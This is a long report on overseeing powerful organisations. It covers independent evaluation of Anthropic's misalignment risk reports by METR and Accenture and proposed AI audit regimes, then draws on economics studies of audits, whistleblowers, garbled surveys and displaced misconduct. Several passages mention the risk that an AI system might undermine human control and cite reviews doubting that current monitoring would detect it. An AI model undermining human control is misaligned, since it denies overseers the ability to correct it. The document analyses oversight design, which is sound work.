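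Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

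The review was a useful check because it gave the public a less flattering account than the company's own. But it had no independent source of evidence, since all the evidence came from Anthropic. One unredacted review also doesn't show that the veto was harmless, because reviewers who know that a company can block their work may soften it before submitting it, just as subordinates don't propose projects they expect their superior to reject.

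Anthropic has since changed the terms. It announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

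METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

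METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing. But they have to trust METR about what the evidence meant, and METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported the company's conclusion that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July had been low. METR added that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR would probably have left that out if it had become merely an ally of the company.

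### Can METR and Accenture be independent of Anthropic?

METR refuses cash from AI companies for its evaluations. Its *Funding update* of August 2026 reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need evaluation fees to survive. But it accepts free use of the companies' models for research.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges points out that free use of models is worth a lot of money, that METR has only about 35 employees, and that Anthropic can remove it at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

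Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as worthless, given what METR has since published, but the point about removal is good. METR's work depends on access, and Tirole's model applies to anything the agent can give or withhold, not just cash. Anthropic would presumably look bad if it expelled its evaluators after a critical report, which gives METR some protection. A reviewer with a legal right of entry would not depend on the company's concern for its reputation.

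Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a more familiar problem. In September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, to test its newest models and their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

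Like the Chinese monitoring firms, Accenture does other business with the organisation it evaluates, and it may care more about that business than about its reputation as an evaluator. Nobody has shown that this has influenced an evaluation.

Anthropic said that money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because neither yet existed. It also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm that has built much of its programming around Claude Code might have trouble being operationally independent of Anthropic.

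### The White House accord and the Illinois law

AI companies will soon have many more auditors. Leading companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

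A company that hires its own auditor normally chooses and pays it, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The timetable is also odd, because the companies will choose their auditors before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

SB 315, a July 2026 Illinois law, requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer could abandon its voluntary pledge after a bad audit, but the legal duty would be harder to escape.

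Still, requiring an audit doesn't ensure that the auditor reports honestly. Laws that require audits commonly leave the company to hire and pay the auditor, and if developers in Illinois hire and pay their own, they can look for a lenient one. Gujarat also required audits, and a plant that failed to submit one risked closure. That threat gave plants a strong reason to obtain a report, whether or not it was accurate.

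### What would a Gujarat scheme for AI need?

The central pool would be fairly easy to set up, since a government could fund it with a levy on a few very large companies. Random assignment would be harder because it needs enough competent auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment had 42 participating audit firms in its first year. If there were only three or four possible evaluators, an AI developer could seek favor with all of them.

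Backchecks of AI audits would be harder still. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify. Two honest auditors might therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so an overseer could not fairly pay them by accuracy.

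An overseer could start with narrow questions that have definite answers, such as whether a company ran the safety tests it described and whether its list of incidents matches its internal records. A second team could recheck a random sample of those answers. For broader judgements about risk, the second team could at least read the redacted evidence and say whether the first team had described it fairly.

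An overseer can also test auditors without repeating their measurements. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the principal changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports the change. An overseer of AI audits could plant a few known errors in the records that auditors examine, and stop using auditors who fail to report them. But the overseer would probably need the company's help to plant the errors, and a company that wanted a friendly auditor could tell the auditor where they were.

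## When do insiders tell the overseer what they know?

An agent can win over an auditor or plan around an inspector, but it can rarely commit a large fraud without some of its own staff knowing. Those people can give an overseer evidence that the agent didn't choose to supply, often with very little effort on the overseer's part. But the agent usually has power over them, which can make it difficult for them to come forward.

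### Who finds corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, leaving out those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who had brought each alleged fraud to light. The frauds are "alleged" because companies almost always settle such suits without admitting anything.

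Some companies revealed the problem themselves, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. In the other 152 cases, somebody else did:

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| The press | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
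| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to check companies' accounts and disclosures, together found fewer than one fraud in five. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the share found by the press rose to 24 percent.

The figure for short sellers is generous, because the researchers credited them with any case in which bets against the company had risen unusually far beforehand. The figure for employees is probably too low, since a journalist or analyst who got the credit may have had a tip from an employee. The researchers also credited whoever started the process, so they assigned Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the Enron whistleblower.

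Employees and industry regulators come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while short sellers and securities regulators have to look for it.

### What informants gained and lost

Among employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82 percent said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many also said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town. Employees who kept quiet may have had even more to lose, since those who spoke up presumably expected to come out of it tolerably well.

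Auditors had little to gain either. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 percent of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light in some other way. Dyck and colleagues found no clear sign that the auditors who exposed fraud won new clients in return. Journalists did better. Of those who broke a story of fraud, 18 percent were promoted within a year, compared with 10 percent of comparable colleagues, though the sample included only 17 journalists who broke such stories.

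Some employees could make a fortune by reporting fraud. A person who brings forward evidence under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the federal government, can collect 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Three of the cases had paid out by the time of the study, and the informants received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waiting five to ten years.

These rewards seem to work. They are most relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of healthcare frauds but only 14 percent of those in other industries, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies. A smaller share of shareholder suits was frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere, which is some evidence against the common objection that rewards attract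 false claims. This evidence is indirect because it measures weak lawsuits by shareholders rather than false tips from employees.

Legal protection for informants had less visible effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies to set up confidential channels for complaints about accounting and strengthened protection against dismissal. Employees' share of detections then fell from 18 to 13 percent. The numbers are small and other rules changed at the same time, so this doesn't show that protection is useless. But a law that protects an informant's current job does little to stop colleagues from shunning her or other employers from refusing to hire her, and it can't save her job if the company goes bankrupt.

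### How many frauds does nobody find?

Studies of exposed frauds leave out the frauds that were never exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many there were. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, and the press, short sellers and their own directors became more suspicious of them.

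The researchers counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, when nobody could have expected the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients. Suppose fraud surfaces at 1 percent of other companies and 3 percent of former Andersen clients. If the two groups were equally dishonest, people normally catch at most one fraud in three, and perhaps fewer, because the extra scrutiny would have missed some too.

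The researchers' estimate of the detection rate was also roughly one in three, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. They estimated that about 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year. These estimates assume that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier studies give that assumption some support, because they found that Andersen's clients corrected their accounts no more often than others did, though it sounds unlikely given how Andersen ended. Other definitions of misconduct gave detection rates of up to about a half.

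Presumably some employees knew about many of the undetected frauds too.

### Why acting on every report can silence people

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, showed that an overseer's promise to investigate every complaint can fail to attract informants. If investigations only ever follow complaints, the agent can infer from an investigation that somebody talked, so it can threaten people in advance.

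Suppose a warehouse worker sees her supervisor stealing. Reporting him is worth 6 to her, perhaps in peace of mind. He warns her that if anyone investigates him, he will do her harm worth $H$. Let $p_1$ be the chance of an investigation if she complains and $p_0$ the chance if she doesn't. The threat keeps her quiet if

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,H > 6$$

When the overseer investigates every complaint and nothing else, a threat of any harm above 6 is enough to keep the insider silent. The supervisor never has to carry out the threat, because without a complaint there is no investigation, and the overseer sees only a warehouse without complaints.

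Suppose the overseer also investigates one supervisor in five at random. Silence no longer protects the worker completely, so the threatened harm has to exceed 7.5. More importantly, the supervisor has to punish her one time in five even though she obeyed him, or his threats will stop working. Punishing her hurts him if he loses a good worker or attracts attention. If the overseer then acts on only 60 percent of complaints, the harm has to exceed 15. At some point the supervisor is better off if he stops threatening her, or stops stealing.

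An overseer can therefore learn more if its response reveals less about whether a worker complained. But this means investigating some honest supervisors and, in the last version, failing to act on some true complaints, which could persuade workers that complaining is pointless. Adding random investigations seems easier to defend than ignoring complaints, and an overseer that already makes surprise inspections can follow up a tip during what looks like an ordinary visit.

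The theory assumes a calculating supervisor who can commit himself to revenge, and a worker who believes he will take it. Where supervisors are less calculating, acting promptly on every complaint may do no harm. But a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, because successful intimidation also produces silence.

### A survey that records some answers as "yes"

The same idea works for surveys. Suppose a company asks 1,000 workers whether their supervisor has harassed them, and software records a random fifth of the answers as "yes" whatever the worker said. Economists call this hard garbling. If 80 workers say "yes" and 920 say "no", the software turns about 184 of the "no" answers into "yes", so the file contains about 264 complaints.

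A supervisor who obtains the file learns little about any one worker. Only 80 of the 264 recorded complaints are real, so a worker listed as complaining has about a 70 percent chance of having said no. She can say the software changed her answer, and the supervisor can't dismiss that.

The company can still recover the total, because it knows how much noise it added. If $\pi$ is the share of answers set to "yes", the estimated share of workers who meant to complain is

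$$\frac{\text{recorded share} - \pi}{1 - \pi} = \frac{0.264 - 0.20}{0.80} = 0.08$$

Chance makes this estimate less precise. If the software decides at random for each worker separately, the typical error from chance alone is about 1.5 percentage points, which is a lot when the true figure is 8. If it picks exactly 200 workers in advance, the error falls to about 0.4 points. But fixed quotas reveal more in a leak. If a supervisor knows that the software marks exactly two workers in every team of ten and sees three complaints from his team, he knows that at least one is real.

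In an older method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, respondents add the noise themselves. Each rolls a die in private and has to say "yes" on certain numbers, regardless of the truth. Many people don't follow the instruction because they don't want a false "yes" on record. If enough of them refuse, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Using software to add the noise avoids this problem, but respondents have to trust that it does what the interviewer promised.

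### Harassment in a Bangladeshi garment firm

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried the method at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. Senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated their staff. When garment workers were surveyed in their communities in an earlier study, 20 percent said they had witnessed physical harassment but only 1 percent said they had suffered it, which gave reason to doubt the answers to direct questions.

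J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* describes a 2021 study in which researchers interviewed 2,245 workers from two plants by phone and assigned them at random to nine groups. Interviewers asked some workers direct questions about the past year and told others that the system would automatically record one answer in five as "yes". The researchers also varied whether interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies, and whether they asked for the worker's team and supervisor.

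| Conduct by the worker's supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase from added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

These increases already exclude the automatic answers. Neither friendly conversation nor leaving out the supervisor's name had a consistent effect of its own, so plausible deniability increased reporting more than reassurance did. Men's reports rose at least as much as women's.

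The experiment shows that workers reported more harassment, but without an independent record, nobody could confirm that every extra report was true. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers did not invent complaints, because of the stigma attached to them. That is plausible in this setting, although the noise that protects honest workers would also protect any who lied. Supervisors also had little reason or time to adapt, because the survey was a single round with no punishment to follow, whereas a monitoring system that ran for years would give them both.

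Teams in the survey had about seven respondents each. The researchers estimated that at least one worker reported threats in 72 percent of teams, sexual harassment in 40 percent and physical harassment in 25 percent. The firm could not dismiss that many supervisors, and it could not fairly dismiss anyone over a record that the software might have created. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers, suggests milder responses such as training, a more thorough yearly review or moving the worker to another team. An overseer who adds noise learns more about how common a problem is but has weaker grounds for acting against any one person.

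### Wirecard: the regulator acted against the critics

Wirecard was a payments company and a member of the DAX 30, then Germany's main share index. In January 2019 the *Financial Times* began publishing allegations of false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office, based on documents from an insider. The share price fell sharply, and short sellers profited.

In February, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, banned investors for two months from making new bets against Wirecard's shares. It had never done this for a single company before. In April it filed a criminal complaint for suspected market manipulation against several short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists.

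BaFin justified the ban by saying that the turmoil in Wirecard's shares threatened confidence in the German market, and that short sellers had targeted the company before, around the time of earlier critical reports. It also saw signs that some traders had known about the newspaper's articles in advance. Munich prosecutors had passed on a warning that another attack was coming and that people were trying to extort money from Wirecard. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, approved the ban.

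People do spread false rumours to profit from a falling share price, and a regulator may have to act before it knows the whole truth. But the warning about extortion had come from Wirecard itself. Whether the critics were manipulating the market depended largely on whether their allegations were false, and BaFin had not established that they were.

BaFin did ask for a check of Wirecard's accounts. In Germany's two-stage system, a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), examined accounts first and BaFin could step in later. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) concluded that BaFin's request was reasonable at first, but that both bodies should have widened the examination before October 2019. Early that year, journalists had questioned whether a large part of Wirecard's business, which it said it ran through partner firms, existed.

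ESMA also found that FREP had not picked Wirecard for examination between 2016 and 2018, despite earlier allegations in the international press. BaFin's financial-reporting team missed relevant articles, including some that had made the share price fall sharply, and did not hear of complaints in time. Some members of BaFin's market-abuse team had traded Wirecard securities. ESMA's reviewers said they had tried to guard against hindsight. They examined only the supervision of financial reporting, so they did not assess the ban that ESMA had approved.

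In June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. Two banks in the Philippines had said documents describing the accounts were false. The company filed for insolvency within days, and in September prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists.

The ban and the complaint backfired in at least one way, because they lent the regulator's credibility to the company. Wirecard's shares jumped on the day of the ban, much as Madoff's investors had taken comfort from the SEC's examinations. It is harder to measure how much the two actions reduced the information BaFin received. In the retaliation model, the agent has to use its own resources to threaten informants, but here the regulator threatened the critics without Wirecard having to do so. Anybody else with evidence against Wirecard could see that BaFin might treat them as a suspect.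 The newspaper kept publishing anyway, and documents it released in October 2019 led Wirecard's supervisory board to order a special audit, which could not verify much of the company's reported profit.

### Informants who are mistaken or want something

BaFin was right that short sellers had a motive, but so do most informants. In the American fraud cases, about 35 percent of the named employees may have wanted to avoid legal liability for the fraud, and 29 percent were in a dispute over their dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the employees' complaints had led to these dismissals or the other way round. Informants can also be badly wrong, as some Iraqi defectors were when they described weapons programmes before the 2003 war.

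Informants with selfish motives exposed many real frauds, so an overseer who dismissed them would lose a good part of its evidence. A selfish motive is a reason to check the claim, which the overseer can do by waiting for more informants or by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word.

Waiting for a second informant works badly when victims are isolated. Only 8 percent of the Bangladeshi teams with one report of sexual harassment had a second, and for threats the figure was 17 percent. A rule requiring two complaints would have missed most cases, as would a scheme that holds each complaint in confidence until another arrives.

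The agent may also isolate victims deliberately. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who faces a heavy punishment if enough people accuse him, so he has reason to limit the number of his victims. A victim who understands this expects her colleagues to have nothing to report, and she fears that her complaint will stand alone and expose her to revenge. Each person's decision to speak then depends more on what she expects others to say than on what happened to her, which makes the reports nearly worthless as evidence. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds the same problem when a court adds up accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one offence.

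One of their remedies is a milder punishment, although the usual instinct is to raise penalties when detection is poor. Tirole's model supports a related point, that a larger fine makes a monitor's silence worth more to the agent. The argument is purely theoretical, and a milder punishment weakens deterrence if the reports would be good anyway.

Independent evidence avoids most of these problems. The insider's documents showed the authorities what to ask about Wirecard, and the banks could have confirmed whether the money existed, regardless of what anyone thought of short sellers. ESMA found that FREP was sometimes slow to ask for contact with the relevant parties. Outside records help less when insiders describe how a person behaves in private, as executives at OpenAI did before its board dismissed the chief executive in 2023.

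Checking a record can also protect the informant. But if an overseer asks for a file that only three people have seen, the agent has a short list of suspects. The informant is much harder to identify if the overseer asks several departments for the same kind of file, or gets a copy from a bank or a customer.

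## Can closer checking make the agent behave worse?

Closer checking can backfire even when inspectors are honest and informants are willing, because people rearrange their work in response to a check and the new arrangement is sometimes worse. But counting all misconduct that moves elsewhere as a failure of the check exaggerates the problem. If an audit stops $100 of theft and $30 of theft then starts somewhere else, total theft has still fallen by $70.

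### Effort moves to what nobody measures

Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the standard account of how a good measurement can do harm. Most jobs include several tasks, some much easier to measure than others.

Suppose a factory employs a mechanic who repairs broken machines and services working ones so that they don't break. Her manager can count repairs but can't easily tell whether she has serviced a machine well. She is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she spends 20 hours on each task, as the manager asks. If $r$ and $s$ are the hours she spends on repairs and servicing, her week is worth

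$$10\sqrt{r} + 10\sqrt{s}$$

to the factory, which comes to about 89. The manager then starts tracking repairs and paying a bonus for them. The mechanic now works 44 hours, but she loses a bonus with every hour of servicing, so she spends all 44 on repairs. Her week is worth only about 66. She is working harder and her repair figures look excellent, but the factory has lost a quarter of the value of her work.

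The loss depends on how much the neglected task matters. If servicing were worth a tenth as much, the bonus would raise the value of her week from about 49 to 66. The loss also depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If good repairs required careful servicing, more attention to one would improve the other.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a flat salary even when it can measure part of the job well. They also suggested dividing the work differently. The factory could pay one mechanic by the repair and another a salary for servicing.

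Displacement of misconduct follows the same logic.

### Ecuador: higher revenue, higher costs

Ecuador's tax authority saw something like this when it began to use independent evidence. It could estimate a firm's revenue from credit card records, customs data, bank records and the tax filings of the firm's customers. In 2011 and 2012, it emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than these sources showed, and asked them to correct their returns.

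*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 10 to 20 percent of the firms did so. Some of the emails never arrived, and the authority had little power over firms that ignored the ones that did, because it could prosecute only after delivering a notice by hand, which it lacked the resources to do.

The firms that declared more revenue also declared 96 cents more in costs for every extra dollar. Since the tax was on profit, they owed very little more. They most often raised "Other Administrative Costs", an item that is hard to verify without a full audit.

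The firms also adjusted their declarations to what the authority knew. Notices about 2009 and 2010 stated the authority's figure for the firm's revenue. Firms that raised their declared revenue after these notices closed 93 cents of every dollar of the gap between their declaration and that figure, and more than a third of those that filed corrections matched it exactly. Notices about 2008 gave no figure, and firms closed only 36 cents per dollar. Stating the figure led firms to declare more revenue, but it also showed them how much they needed to declare to match the authority's information. The figure was usually too low, because nobody reports most cash sales to the authority.

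For firms that were given the figure, taxable profit therefore rose by about

$$0.93 \times (1 - 0.96) \approx 0.04$$

dollars for each dollar of hidden revenue the authority had found.

Carrillo and colleagues concluded that at least some of the added costs were probably fake, rather than real costs that firms had forgotten to report along with their sales. Honest mistakes are less plausible because 28 percent of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue at all, and over half of the gaps exceeded $50,000. If firms had left out part of their business by mistake, its profit rate should also have resembled that of the part they had reported, but the study found no such relation. Other added costs may have been real, since some firms seem to understate both sales and costs to look too small to be worth auditing.

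The notices brought in about $2 million. If the firms that filed corrections had matched the authority's revenue figures and not changed their reported costs, they would have paid around $23 million. The notices were disappointing, but they didn't backfire, because emails are cheap and the government collected some tax. To catch the false costs, the government would have needed the expensive audits that the notices were supposed to replace.

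### Indonesian roads: less theft, more jobs for relatives

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a field experiment in Indonesia that measured both what audits improved and part of what they displaced. In 2003, 608 villages were about to surface dirt roads with grants of roughly $8,800 each. A village normally had about a 4 percent chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. Olken chose some of the villages at random, and these learned before construction began that the agency would certainly audit them and announce its findings at a village meeting.

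To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. He also had four short test roads built under supervision to find out how much material is normally lost without theft.

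Villages that were not promised an audit couldn't account for 27.7 percent of road spending, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that were. The estimated reduction ranged from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method, and chance could explain the smallest estimate.

The auditors examined the accounts and the site, but not who got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than officials' relatives in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were about 14 points more likely. About 30 percent of all households surveyed had someone working on the road.

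Olken found no clear sign that officials who feared an audit hired more people with wide social connections in the village, as they should have if they just wanted workers they could trust. Relatives were also more likely to hold the better-paid jobs. He considered this evidence of favouritism suggestive but not conclusive.

Even if every extra job given to a relative was a favour, the relatives did work on the road, and the road contained more of the material the village had paid for. Olken calculated that the audits were well worth their cost.

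What checkers care about also affects what they catch. In another part of the experiment, Olken sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials had to explain their spending. This reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but it didn't reduce missing materials, which were a much larger part of the budget. A labourer has a strong reason to ask about his own pay, but each villager loses very little from missing gravel.

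### Chile: officials avoided auctions because auctions had more checks

A check can make even an honest agent behave worse. If the recommended way of doing a job exposes people to more criticism, careful people may choose another way.

*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that audits of Chile's public bodies led them to buy goods through fewer auctions. These bodies can buy by auction, which any qualified firm may enter, or by direct contract with a supplier they pick. The government had been encouraging auctions because they are more open, and leaders of the Comptroller, the national audit agency, had assumed that audits would, if anything, lead to more of them.

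In 2011 and 2012, the Comptroller used a score, based mainly on size, to help decide which bodies to audit. Those just above a cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to get an audit than those just below it. The two groups were otherwise much alike, and nobody in either group knew the score existed. If their later purchases differ sharply at the cutoff, the audits are the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

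Among bodies just above the cutoff, the share of later spending that went through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower, and the share that went through direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher. Only about one body in six was audited because of the cutoff, so the effect on those bodies was presumably several times larger. Gerardino and colleagues warned that they could not estimate precisely how much larger from their data.

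More than half of the additional direct contracts were justified by an "emergency", which is hard to check afterwards. New suppliers won fewer contracts. Prices rose by 10 to 15 percent for a small group of products with comparable prices and a large shift in purchasing method, but this sample is too narrow to show what happened to prices in general.

The likely reason was in the auditors' checklist, which contained 53 possible checks aimed especially at auctions and only 4 to 7 aimed at direct contracts. Suppose an official makes a mistake on 5 percent of the steps that auditors can check, whichever method she uses. If they check $n$ steps, the chance that they find at least one mistake is

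$$1 - 0.95^n$$

That is 93 percent for 53 checks and 23 percent for 5. She is equally careful in both cases, but she is much more likely to get into trouble in the auction.

In practice the gap was narrower, because many checks applied to both kinds of purchase. The Comptroller carried out extra audits in 2015 to record what auditors did with each of 105 contracts:

| Per contract | Auction | Direct contract |
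|---|---|---|
| Checks made | 51 | 19 |
| Infractions found | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Chance of a formal follow-up investigation | 24% | 12% |

The difference in checks between the two methods hardly changed when Gerardino and colleagues accounted for the product and the amount spent, so it probably didn't arise because larger or more complicated purchases attract more checks. About 90 percent of the extra checks also concerned how the official had chosen the supplier, which is where the two methods differ most.

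Few officials thought an infraction was very likely to cost them their jobs. They worried more about reprimands and damage to their careers and reputations. In a later survey of 213 procurement officers, 73 percent said the consequences of such infractions were at least as bad as a 5 percent pay cut.

Gerardino and colleagues also considered whether officials expected to escape scrutiny after an audit, or were too busy with the auditors to organise auctions. Neither explanation fits well, because the chance of another audit the next year didn't fall and the typical officer spent only five hours on the whole audit process.

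The difference between the two groups roughly halved in the second year. This is only partly reassuring, because some of the gap may have closed as officials below the cutoff also began to avoid auctions. They could receive an audit later or hear about one from colleagues.

This case has the strongest evidence of a true backfire in this section. The audits made purchasing less competitive, the opposite of what the government wanted. They also deprived the overseer of useful allies, because firms that lose an auction have a reason to look for irregularities and complain, while a direct contract based on one quote has no losing bidders.

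### India: health officials hollowed out the scheme

In 2002 and 2003, surveyors in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India, found that village health centres were closed 56 percent of the time, mostly because the nurse hadn't come to work. Seva Mandir, a local charity, later agreed with the government to monitor some of the nurses.

The nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a password-protected clock. The health administration said it would dock the pay of any nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month, and suspend her if she did so for a second month. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, measured attendance separately through unannounced visits.

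In centres with one nurse, Seva Mandir monitored attendance on Mondays. From May to October 2006, 59 percent of monitored nurses were present on Mondays, compared with 30 percent of the others. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43 percent in both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were slightly less likely to be present than the others. In centres with two nurses, the scheme helped for longer, but the benefit had also disappeared by the end.

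The official records didn't show the decline, because nurses reported more and more "exempt days", when they were supposedly doing surveys or immunisations in the field. Some nurses also had problems with their clocks, and a few of the clocks looked as if they had been thrown at a wall.

The health administration could have noticed the increase in exempt days. Local health officials were supposed to verify these days, and Seva Mandir sent the district's chief medical officer data and graphs showing the increase. When Banerjee and colleagues asked for the officials' own lists of exempt days, the officials would not share them.

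The head of the district had wanted the scheme, so health officials could hardly refuse to take part. But the nurses were pressing them to end it. By tolerating the exemptions, the officials could satisfy the nurses without openly defying the head of the district. Patients put little pressure on the officials, because most had long ago turned to private healers and doctors, and the number of patients didn't rise when the nurses came to work.

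A regulator can replace inspectors who collude with the agent, but here the charity's monitoring was honest and the officials who controlled the penalties undermined it. Absent nurses had previously been breaking the rules, but under the scheme they often had an accepted excuse, so the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining anyone.

Seva Mandir had used a similar scheme in its own schools, where teachers were absent 40 percent of the time. The scheme halved their absence, and the effect lasted much longer than it did with the nurses. The nurses' initial response shows that they could be persuaded to come to work too, so the different outcomes probably had more to do with who ran the schemes than with the teachers and nurses themselves. In the schools, the organisation that wanted the teachers to attend also decided what happened if they didn't.

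### Resentment and lost initiative

Managers often worry that employees will take close supervision as an insult and do only the minimum. The best-known evidence comes from a laboratory game between two strangers. One player, the agent, has 120 points and may give some to the other, the principal, who receives two points for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal can leave the choice free or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if one were required, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set the minimum.

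Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, found that most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who gave less described the minimum as a sign of distrust. The overall effect on the principal depended on how high the minimum was.

A weak control can be worse than none because it offends generous agents while getting little from selfish ones. Suppose half of agents would freely give 40 points and half would give nothing, for an average of 20. With a minimum of 5, the selfish agents give 5. If the generous agents take offense and give only 15, the average falls to 10. With a minimum of 20, the selfish agents give 20, so even if the generous agents take offense and give only 25, the average rises to 22.5.

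The size of the effect is doubtful. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants in all. They largely confirmed that agents held back in response to control, but this usually didn't outweigh what the principal gained from the minimum.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to real oversight. In the game, another person had just chosen to impose a rule on the participants, whereas an accountant expects an audit every year and may not take it personally. An agent that is already trying to deceive its overseer also has little goodwill to lose. The risk of resentment is therefore a better reason to avoid pointless controls on trustworthy agents than to avoid checking suspect ones.

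Outside the laboratory, supervision can also reduce people's initiative just by obstructing their work. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought supplies for public offices, and government accountants had to approve their spending. The researchers gave some officers more freedom from the accountants, offered others a bonus for good performance, and did both for a third group.

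Giving officers more freedom reduced the prices they paid by about 9 percent, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where the accountant tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average, but they helped where the accountant didn't cause delays.

This resembles Aghion and Tirole's prediction that a subordinate will put less work into plans his superior may override. But the supervisors in Pakistan did much of their damage by delaying purchases, not by exercising better judgement. Where supervisors approved purchases promptly, removing them helped less and rewarding the officers helped more.

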